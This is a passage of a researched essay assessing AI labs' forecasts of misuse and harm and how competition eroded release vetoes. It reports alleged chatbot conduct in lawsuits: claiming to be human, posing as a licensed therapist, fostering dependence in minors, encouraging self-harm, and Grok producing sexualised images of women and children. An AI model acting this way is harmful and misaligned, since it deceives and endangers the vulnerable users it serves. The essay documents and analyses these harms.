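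The tweets in the "Fish Food" case are the closest thing to a test of what the model contributed. One user generated seven tweets with a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, posted by an account with 827. The comparison is rough because the tweets were worded differently, but it supports OpenAI's view that an account's number of followers mattered more than the use of AI.

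Older methods such as plagiarism also remain competitive with generating text. The operators of the International Burke Institute's website used scholarly articles to make it look respectable, and they stole most of them. OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

Even 150,000 views would not show that anyone changed their mind. The Breakout Scale measures spread rather than persuasion, and OpenAI did not survey the people who saw the posts. Its reports also leave out operations that run downloadable models on their own computers, and they probably over-represent careless operators. Because OpenAI sells the model, it also has an interest in describing misuse as something it has found and stopped. The safest conclusion is that the known campaigns achieved little through AI-generated text, while better-hidden ones may have done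 more.

### Clark's verdict: the right risks at the wrong time

In June 2024, Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later moved to Anthropic, reviewed its predictions in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He concluded that every misuse the announcement listed had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He also thought the effects had so far been less significant than he and his colleagues had expected. In his view, they had missed the most disruptive use of language models, which was by people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, with no particular wish to deceive or hurt anyone.

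Clark attributed the error to OpenAI's staff imagining what an evil version of themselves, with similar skill and money, would do with GPT-2. Few such groups exist. Misuse became widespread only once anyone could type a request into a simple website.

In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that someone might build an easy public interface for generating text in bulk. They compared it to an app for making deepfakes and a tool for knocking websites offline, but said it was hard to predict when it would appear. OpenAI released such an interface three years later.

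Clark also criticised the evidence behind the original list. OpenAI had tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, which he thought had helped to ground the discussion, but it had warned about impersonation without running any experiment. Having GPT-2 try to converse as a particular person would probably have shown how quickly it lost track of the conversation, and so how far off that danger was.

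Clark doubted that withholding GPT-2 had done much good. Doubling the usual estimate to be cautious, he put the cost of training it in 2019 at $100,000. He thought it would cost no more than $500 by 2024, a 200-fold fall. Willison gave an even lower figure. Clark argued that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so quickly. He also suspected that the partial release had encouraged others to publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. OpenGPT-2 offers some support for this, since Solaiman and colleagues report that the Brown students published it partly to show that a copy was feasible. Clark's explanation is less convincing for groups that had their own reasons to build a model.

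Clark used these lessons to argue against strict rules for AI, such as licences for developers. Those rules would have applied to his employer, so his conclusions call for some caution. But he was also admitting his own mistake, and his account of the timing agrees with the evidence from other sources.

### Whether the fear was simply mistaken

Clark judges OpenAI fairly kindly. A harsher critic could say that the forecast was wrong because OpenAI warned about GPT-2, and GPT-2 did no noticeable harm. On this view, fraud committed with a far more capable model from 2025 does not vindicate the warning.

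OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for less than nine months, so a harm that arrived three or more years later could not have justified that delay. The delay also doesn't explain why the harm failed to appear, because the full model had been public for half a year when OpenAI's researchers again found no successful misuse. If a forecast has no date, its defenders can always say the harm is still to come.

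Weiss used the weakest version of GPT-2 to write most of the comments on a federal proposal, and people could not pick them out. The model was already good enough for short texts that someone had sorted by hand, so the critic goes too far in concluding that it was harmless because it was too weak. There seems to have been no dishonest person with Weiss's skills who thought it worth the trouble. OpenAI was roughly right about what GPT-2 could do in this case, but it expected people to do it sooner than they did.

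A defender might add that OpenAI's staff also meant the delay as practice for stronger models, and the absence of misuse does not count against that purpose. But they did not emphasise this reason in public. If they had presented the delay mainly as practice, they would have relied less on a forecast that could turn out wrong.

For today's stronger models, the hardest of the five questions is whether withholding would change anything. Hosting a model gives its owner some control. Three of the criminal services in *Malla*, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped working in January 2024 when OpenAI retired the older models they depended on. But they had been able to use those models until then, and they closed because the models were gone, not because OpenAI had caught them.

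A determined group can also switch to another model if one refuses. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The progress reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers.

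## Did the forecasts about chatbots and image generators come true?

OpenAI feared that malicious people would use GPT-2 to deceive others. Google said it mainly feared that Meena and LaMDA would give ordinary users unsafe, biased or false replies. Chatbots have since given many such replies, but the gravest allegations concern users, some of them children, who became attached to a chatbot over months. Google's researchers had considered attachment, though nobody has reported it as a reason for withholding either model. The companies that restricted image generators in 2022 were right to expect stereotypes and abuse, but they put less emphasis on sexual images of real people and of children, which have become the best-documented harm.

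### Unsafe, biased and false replies

As feared, chatbots gave false replies as soon as companies released them widely. Fox Business reports that Google's and Microsoft's February 2023 previews both contained factual errors. Users of tools built on LaMDA's technology said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared such a model to a child who thinks it has to answer and makes up something plausible.

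The chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine also gave some users aggressive or disturbing replies. Microsoft's response included limiting the length of chats, which suggests the trouble tended to build up over a long conversation. Google's safety tests for LaMDA were very unlikely to reveal this, because Thoppilan and colleagues told testers to stop after five to ten exchanges.

Slightly prejudiced replies are harder to check than claims about a restaurant, because users rarely see what the chatbot would have told somebody else. Thoppilan and colleagues gave the example of a model that seldom mentions women as chief executives when it discusses management. No single reply would break a rule, so users would have little to complain about. Complaints and lawsuits are therefore a poor guide to how much harm biased chatbots have done.

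### Whether Google's researchers foresaw attachment

In January 2020, Google researchers Adiwardana and Luong presented the human-like manner of their chatbot Meena as a benefit. They suggested that such a chatbot could make interactions with computers more human and lead to "relatable interactive movie and videogame characters". Their announcement did not discuss the risk that users might become too attached to these characters. Adiwardana, better known as Daniel De Freitas, later co-founded a company that offered similar characters.

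Other researchers did worry about this. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper Google had wanted Timnit Gebru to retract, warned that people readily treat fluent text as if somebody meant it.

The most detailed forecast came from DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks, based on work they had finished that summer. They thought people might trust a human-like chatbot too much, even when they knew it was a machine, and might turn to it for psychotherapy. They also warned that people might confide feelings that a company could use to build addictive products. In their invented example, a chatbot tells an anxious user it is "a fully qualified CBT practitioner" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment).

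Weidinger and colleagues labelled these risks "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet shown how likely they were. They gave a mild example of psychological harm, in which a user might be disappointed by a chatbot unsuited to the task. They did not predict how many people would suffer or when.

Google's own LaMDA paper followed in January 2022. Thoppilan and colleagues mentioned dependence in a single parenthesis, citing a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had built a simple chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Thoppilan and colleagues also warned that people might talk to LaMDA without knowing it was artificial, or ascribe a personality to it, and that this could lead to deception or manipulation even if nobody intended it.

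By September 2022, DeepMind had turned part of this concern into rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot called Sparrow that was trained to follow 23 rules, including not pretending to have a human identity and not claiming feelings or opinions. Testers who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues said the rules had to be expanded substantially before anyone used them in the real world. They also limited Sparrow to answering questions, partly because harm is harder to define in casual chat.

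Google and its sister laboratory foresaw both attachment and human-like deception, but had no good way to measure attachment. Google scored LaMDA's safety one reply at a time. The demographic survey of its testers listed no age group below 18, and a conversation of ten exchanges is too short for anyone to become dependent. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) discusses harmful cases in which each reply was fluent, warm and suitable in its context, but the whole series harmed the user. A chatbot could get a perfect score on LaMDA's safety test and still cause this kind of harm.

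### Character.AI as a natural test

De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the two researchers who had pressed Google to release its chatbot, launched Character.AI in 2022. Character.AI is the closest thing to a natural test of what Google had feared, because the same people released similar technology without Google's restrictions.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised allegations that the service's characters stuttered to suggest nerves and wrote "Uhm", that the app displayed moving dots as if the characters were typing, and that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. DeepMind had trained Sparrow to avoid claiming to be a person.

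Character.AI's model and product differed from Meena, however. Google trained Meena on conversations with no more than seven turns of context, so it was poorly suited to a long relationship. The rules for LaMDA also prohibited sexually suggestive content and anything that promoted self-harm. One of the proposals Google turned down would have given access only to outside researchers, whereas Character.AI's app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

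These differences make Character.AI's record weaker evidence about whether Google's veto was wise. The record is relevant to the proposal for a public demo, at least one without strict filters, but it is little help in judging whether Google should have let a few dozen adult researchers examine Meena.

### The allegations in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the family, calls the case the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company in its summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

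According to the complaint, Sewell became dependent on the app within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one character, whom he felt he had fallen in love with. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. One of the characters he talked to posed as a "licensed CBT therapist", almost exactly the example that DeepMind's researchers had invented in 2021.

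Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots had drawn her son into sexual role-play (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who could help. She also said that the platform had no way to alert an adult, and that a character urged him to "come home" to her shortly before he died.

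Garcia also said users spent an average of more than two hours a day with the characters. At one exchange a minute, that would be at least 120 exchanges a day, or 12 times the longest conversation in LaMDA's safety tests.

She argued that the founders had put speed first, and quoted Shazeer as saying that he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can" and let people use it as they wished. His remarks are good evidence of how he approached the launch, but not that he expected children to become attached to the characters. The LaMDA paper, which mentioned dependence, lists both founders among its dozens of authors, but this does not establish that either of them wrote or noticed that passage.

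A second suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), concerned two children in Texas, aged 17 and 11. The families alleged that chatbots had encouraged the older child to harm himself, turned him against his parents and suggested that killing them was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Their lawyers also claimed that Google had refused to release Meena because it considered the technology "too dangerous". Former employees had reported a milder reason, that Meena fell short of Google's principles on safety and fairness. The press had similarly exaggerated OpenAI's statement about GPT-2.

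### Google's position and the court's ruling

Google denied responsibility. A spokesperson told Law360 that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In court, Google said it had only invested in Character Technologies and supplied it with services.

The family's lawyers alleged a closer connection, claiming that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google and that Character.AI could not have existed without specialised computing that Google supplied from 2023. They also alleged that the founders set up the company to avoid Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the report that Sundar Pichai asked both men to stay.

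On 21 May 2025, the judge dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the rest of the case to proceed, including the claims against Google. At this stage of a US lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish any of the facts.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also held that if Google's researchers had found dangers in LaMDA, and if Character.AI was built on LaMDA, someone could plausibly infer that Google knew the product was defective. To show what Google knew, the allegations quoted the paper that the company had asked Gebru to retract. Google had disputed the quality of that research about four years earlier.

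This inference could have failed at a trial. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge could not yet consider whether Google or Character.AI had fixed the problems after 2021. She also noted that Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly, would not by itself make Google a component supplier.

### The licensing deal and the settlements

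On 2 August 2024, after Sewell's death but before his mother sued, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google also rehired the company's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas. Shazeer became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits*.

The deal shows that Google valued the technology and the people. Its executives may still have thought open-ended chatbots were dangerous, since a company can license a model without offering the same product.

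In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits, including Garcia's. The other families came from states including Colorado, Texas and New York. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability.

A settlement doesn't prove that Character.AI caused a death or that anyone at Google foresaw one. Companies settle for many reasons, including legal costs, bad publicity and the risk of losing before a jury. Because the cases settled, the public may never see the evidence a trial would have tested, such as full chat records and experts' opinions on what else was happening in each child's life.

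The lawsuits cannot show how common the harm is either. People had downloaded the app more than 10 million times by November 2024, so its users must have included many troubled teenagers, some of whom it did not harm and some of whom it may have helped. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to follow similar teenagers who did and did not use it. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but that figure measures only how many might be at risk.

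Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Lawyers for the families worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off children who had become dependent. One of the main arguments for hosted access is that a company can withdraw a model if it turns out to be harmful, but withdrawal may itself hurt people who have become attached to the model.

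### Similar claims against OpenAI

The alleged harms extend beyond Character.AI and products sold as companions. Nolan describes suits against OpenAI over the deaths of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas. The Texas student's family alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to ignore them. OpenAI denied that its products were responsible for Raine's death.

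On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

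These allegations are unproven, but they involve both harms Google had named and harms it had left to future research. LaMDA's rules covered medical advice and self-harm. A chatbot gradually reinforcing a delusion is more like dependence, which LaMDA's safety score could not measure.

### Stereotypes in generated images

Weidinger and colleagues left out systems that combine language with pictures, which they thought needed a separate assessment. The reasons developers gave for restricting their image generators in 2022 are therefore the best record of their fears about these models.

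Google's prediction about stereotypes was accurate. It had withheld Imagen partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender roles. For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg generated more than 5,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released for anyone to download. Women appeared in only about 3% of the pictures of judges, although they made up 34% of judges in the United States.

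Measuring stereotypes in pictures is easier than measuring their effects. A single picture of a male judge harms nobody, and it is hard to find out whether millions of them change what people expect of judges. The forecast was right that image generators would produce stereotyped pictures, but there is little evidence about the resulting harm.

Developers also gave less thought to the side effects of correcting bias. In February 2024, Google's Gemini responded to requests for German soldiers of 1943 with pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The company stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on the problem.

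### Sexual images of real people

OpenAI withheld the full version of GLIDE, its 2021 image generator, because of the risk of disinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. In May 2023, US share prices briefly dipped after an apparently AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. But pornography was already the most common use of deepfakes before GLIDE. *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Deeptrace, a company that tracked them, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were pornographic.

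In the document on DALL·E 2's risks, OpenAI's staff had called targeted harassment of individuals a principal concern, particularly when users could edit an existing photograph.

Other people built services to make the kind of images that OpenAI had tried to prevent. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. He said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, but it suggests large demand. Users could target classmates as well as famous people.

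The best-known case of 2026 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. Fortune reported on 9 January that Musk had restricted Grok's image tools after a wave of non-consensual deepfakes of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

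Grok ran on xAI's servers, so the company could have refused such requests from the start. Hosting a model gives a company the means to prevent abuse, but the company still has to use them. By 2026 the risk was also no longer speculative, so xAI's failure to refuse the requests is harder to excuse as a lack of foresight.

### Child sexual abuse material

Google's researchers had warned that LAION-400M, one of the collections they used to train Imagen, contained pornography and other harmful material. Stability AI's partners trained Stable Diffusion on part of LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M with links to nearly six billion captioned images on the web.

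In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Thiel used LAION's own scores to select the images in its collection most likely to be explicit, then compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. He identified more than 3,200 suspected cases, and outside child protection specialists confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the collection offline.

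The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million of the total, and Thiel did not claim that they alone enabled Stable Diffusion to produce abusive images. A model that has learned from pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Removing sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data was therefore a sensible precaution by OpenAI against this risk as well as against illegal images in the data.

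The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material, examined how offenders were using the new generators in October 2023. It found 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark web forum over one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under British law. Most of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. The analysts also found offenders adapting openly available models to produce new images of children who had already been abused.

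This is the strongest evidence for withholding the weights of an image generator. Offenders could run a downloaded model at home, where its maker could not see their requests or cut them off. The harm was well documented little more than a year after Stable Diffusion's release. But the figures from one forum cannot show how much abuse material exists in total, or how much of it offenders would have obtained by other means.

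### Kind, scale and timing

On the five questions applied earlier to text generators, the forecasts about chatbots and image generators have a mixed record.

| Harm feared | Harm observed | Harm missed or underrated |
|---|---|---|
| False chatbot replies | Errors in the first public previews; alleged dangerous medical advice | Alleged reinforcement of a user's delusions over many exchanges |
| Offensive or biased chatbot replies | Hostile replies from Bing; little evidence on bias in daily use | Harm from replies that are warm and agreeable |
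| Dependence on human-like chatbots | Allegations in lawsuits, many involving minors | Romantic and sexual role-play with children |
| Stereotyped images | Confirmed in tests of Stable Diffusion | False historical pictures caused by correcting for bias |
| Disinformation and deepfakes | Some widely shared fake news pictures | The scale of sexual fakes of private individuals |
| Pornography and abuse in training data | Abuse images linked from LAION-5B | Offenders adapting public models to make new abuse images |

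Google correctly predicted the kind of replies its chatbots might give, and such replies appeared almost immediately after release. It made no prediction about scale. Its researchers identified dependence, but they treated it as a limitation of their tests rather than a condition for release. The first death at issue in the lawsuits came four years after the Meena announcement and two years after the LaMDA paper. Nobody can say how often chatbots cause serious psychological harm until better studies exist.

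The forecasts about image generators were more accurate on timing than OpenAI's forecast about GPT-2. Stereotypes were visible immediately, and serious sexual abuse followed within about a year of the first capable downloadable model. The companies' warnings gave no numbers on scale to compare with the later record. The companies were right to expect deepfakes, but GLIDE's developers emphasised disinformation when the evidence already pointed to pornography.

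Withholding model weights made the clearest difference for images. People could remove the filters from Stable Diffusion at home but not from DALL·E 2, although Stable Diffusion's availability limited the value of withholding DALL·E 2. Access to the weights was not the main issue in the lawsuits over companion chatbots, since Character.AI and OpenAI ran their models on servers they controlled. Age limits, rules on sexual role-play and a way to interrupt conversations about suicide would have addressed the alleged harms more directly than keeping the weights secret.

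## How competition weakened the vetoes

In the summer of 2022, Google and Anthropic had capable chatbots, LaMDA and the first version of Claude, but were keeping them from the general public. Over the following months, Meta put two language models online and both embarrassed the company, which gave its competitors little reason to hurry. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later.

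### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it had about 50 employees when it finished training Claude. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said that it did not want to speed up AI progress and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. Anthropic began deploying Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

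Amodei has since described the motive as fear of a race. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Amodei wanted to avoid provoking competitors into building bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a 2026 podcast interview that NDTV quotes, Amodei said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

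Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, gave a different reason. After spending several weeks at Anthropic, he wrote that employees feared how people might misuse Claude.

It matters whether the decision was based on fear of misuse or fear of a race. Misuse comes from the chatbot's own users, and the company can reduce the harm by vetting customers or filtering replies. Once a rival has released a chatbot, a second one adds less danger, but the company still has to deal with its own users. In a race, the harm comes from competitors who cut their testing short. Filters don't prevent that, because even a perfectly harmless chatbot could start a race if it impressed people enough. Offering only hosted access doesn't prevent it either, since a popular demo would alarm competitors as much as published weights.

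Anthropic's veto rested on fear of starting a race, so it also ended when OpenAI launched first. Amodei told the podcast that once another company had launched, Anthropic concluded that "now we can release our model".

Anthropic's behaviour fits the fear of a race better than the fear of misuse. It launched Claude less than four months after ChatGPT and attributed the timing to what competitors had made public. But employees may well have worried about misuse too. Roose reports that Claude 2 took months to release partly because Anthropic's testers kept finding new ways it could be dangerous.

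Perrigo attributes the decision to Amodei. Singh, in *Anthropic*, a November 2026 article in Open Magazine, adds that employees debated the question on the company's Slack. Some wanted to wait because a successful Claude would lead other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots. Others presumably wanted to go ahead, and if so, the decision meets all four conditions for a release veto. Nobody has publicly identified those who favored release or set out their arguments.

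Amodei thinks the world "gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably lost its chance to lead the consumer market. In 2024 he told Perrigo that he suspected he had made the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo put the likely cost at billions of dollars. The loss did not ruin the company, which was worth around $1.5 trillion by November 2026. Anthropic also benefited from the decision, which many people who work on AI safety took as evidence that it would put safety before money.

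Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. A company that waits alone is like the player who cooperates and is betrayed. Players can sometimes escape the dilemma by agreeing to cooperate, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not known to have had an agreement to wait.

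Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believed language models carried existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Amodei replied that if Anthropic never shipped anything, the models people used would not be the safe ones. He has a point where a market already exists, but any company that believes its own product is the safest can use the same argument to end a veto as soon as a competitor launches.

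### Meta's two public failures

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet, on 5 August 2022. Any adult in the United States could try it on a public website if they acknowledged that it might produce false or offensive statements. Within days, people had posted examples of it repeating antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about the 2020 presidential election.

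Meta kept the demo online. It argued that public testing was painful but necessary, and reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. That figure isn't comparable to LaMDA's 4.8% of unsafe replies, because Google's testers had set out to provoke LaMDA and paid judges checked every reply. Most of BlenderBot's visitors were probably just chatting, and few people bother to report a bad reply.

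Galactica followed on 15 November. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers and other reference works, and presented it as a tool that could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. It also produced convincing nonsense, such as a history of bears in space that users had asked for. Scientists complained that it invented papers and attributed them to real researchers. Meta took the demo down after about two days but left the weights available for download.

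Meta removed the Galactica demo, which had produced the embarrassing examples, but left the weights available. This suggests that it did not mainly fear people using the model to fabricate research, since anyone with the weights could do so without supervision. Google had made a similar distinction in 2020, when it ruled out a demo of Meena but said it might release the weights.

These two releases show that a company does not necessarily lift a veto because a rival has released a model first. Google opened AI Test Kitchen, which offered conversations about dogs, three weeks after BlenderBot 3 appeared, and Anthropic kept Claude private throughout. If anything, Meta's experience supported the case for caution.

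### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT 13 days after Meta withdrew the Galactica demo. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), an article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, describes how the launch came about, based on interviews with current and former employees. In autumn 2022, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 when a rumour spread among the staff that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. In November, OpenAI's leaders told employees to launch a chatbot within weeks by adding a chat window to GPT-3.5, an existing and less powerful model.

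The leaders called the launch a "low-key research preview" and said it would teach them, before GPT-4 came out, how people used such a system. Employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Even the board of directors had little part in the decision. Helen Toner, then a member, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

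Anthropic had kept Claude private to avoid putting pressure on competitors. If the rumour did affect the timing, the veto partly failed, because OpenAI would have hurried in the belief that Claude, or something like it, was coming. The secrecy would then have given OpenAI a chance to be first without preventing the race. This possibility also makes Amodei's estimate of a few months gained less certain, because he assumes that OpenAI would have launched when it did anyway.

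The evidence for this is thin. Hao and Warzel relied on unnamed sources, and a rumour circulating in an office is not necessarily why its leaders act. OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020 and had other reasons to want a popular product. Still, a rumour about Anthropic would help to explain why OpenAI rushed the launch when GPT-4 was only months away.

OpenAI also abandoned one of its own restrictions when it launched ChatGPT. It had not wanted customers to use GPT-3 to build chatbots that would discuss any topic, as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had some reason to change its mind, because it had trained its newer models to follow instructions better and to decline some requests. But it released ChatGPT to everyone at once, whereas developers had waited 17 months for open access to GPT-3.

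Perrigo notes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had been worrying about for years, a benefit a private chatbot could not have had. Amodei testified to the US Senate the following July.

### Google's change of policy

Google employees asked whether ChatGPT represented a "missed opportunity", and Jeff Dean told staff in December 2022 that reputational risk was a reason to move conservatively, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

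That caution was already weakening. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. According to these sources, senior leaders declared a "code red" that month and became willing to take more risk. They reasoned that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

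The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google had also set up a "green lane" to speed up reviews of fairness and ethics. Employees responsible for the safety of new products told Bloomberg that managers had instructed them not to obstruct or try to kill the generative AI tools.

Google scored products in several categories to assess whether they were ready for release. Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation group, discussed these scores with her staff in December. Products still had to reach 100% for child safety. But on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" when a product launched, and that the score didn't need to reach 99%.

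Google has not explained how it calculated the score, so outsiders cannot tell what 80% meant. A lower target may have been sensible, because no language model is free of bias and a company that insists on near perfection will never release one. The timing is harder to defend, since Google had learned nothing new about the harm that biased chatbots cause and the main change since November was the competition. Meena's developers had worked for years without a target score, and the first target became public because a manager was suggesting that products could fall short of it.

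### The Bard risk review

Google announced Bard in February 2023 and asked employees to test it. Insurance Journal reports that one employee called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. One employee posted a message asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

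In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that concluded Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled them. Nico Grant and Karen Weise of The New York Times reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023) that two reviewers had recommended against the launch, and that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

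Gennai disputed this description. She told The New York Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to the analysis. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

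Outsiders cannot judge whether she made the risks look smaller without seeing both versions of the document. But her account does not contradict the most important fact, that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch and could not. If she is right about the procedure, labeling the launch an "experiment" affected Google's internal review as well as the public, because it took away the reviewers' chance to recommend a refusal.

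Google may also have followed its own rules, which required a full review before the launch of any large language model but set no standard the model had to meet. Senior leaders read the review of Bard and went ahead with the launch. Leaders at the same level had rejected the earlier chatbot on safety grounds. The reviewers' objections had influenced decisions while their superiors also wanted to wait.

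Some employees thought Google had made the right choice. They told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others believed that public feedback would improve the technology faster. Gaurav Nemade, who had been the product manager for the Meena chatbot, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. According to Fox Business, Google told reporters that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if the chatbot wasn't perfect.

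### What written commitments changed

In its March 2023 statement, Anthropic promised to make commitments that outsiders could read and check. It would develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. It published these commitments that September. Amodei hoped they would start a "race to the top", in which competitors felt pressure to match Anthropic's safeguards and governments later made them compulsory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

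Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told Perrigo in 2024 that a voluntary process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments needed to set the thresholds.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, listed this among his criticisms of the company that October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the exchange that followed. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic could influence the industry far more if it stayed among the leaders. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". Her older objection was that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes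 at the expense of harms from existing chatbots.

A written policy made a company's retreat easier to see. Google lowered its expectations for fairness at an internal meeting, and the public learned of it four months later because someone gave Bloomberg the details. Anthropic had to change a published document, so critics could compare the old text with the new and ask for an explanation. But Anthropic could still rewrite the policy whenever it chose, and did so when competition made the original promise harder to keep.

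Anthropic gave investors a similar message when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone and wanted most such measures to apply to the whole industry. Yet Amodei had told CBS News in September that the speed of progress was a sign that "we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*).

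### Mythos and GPT-2

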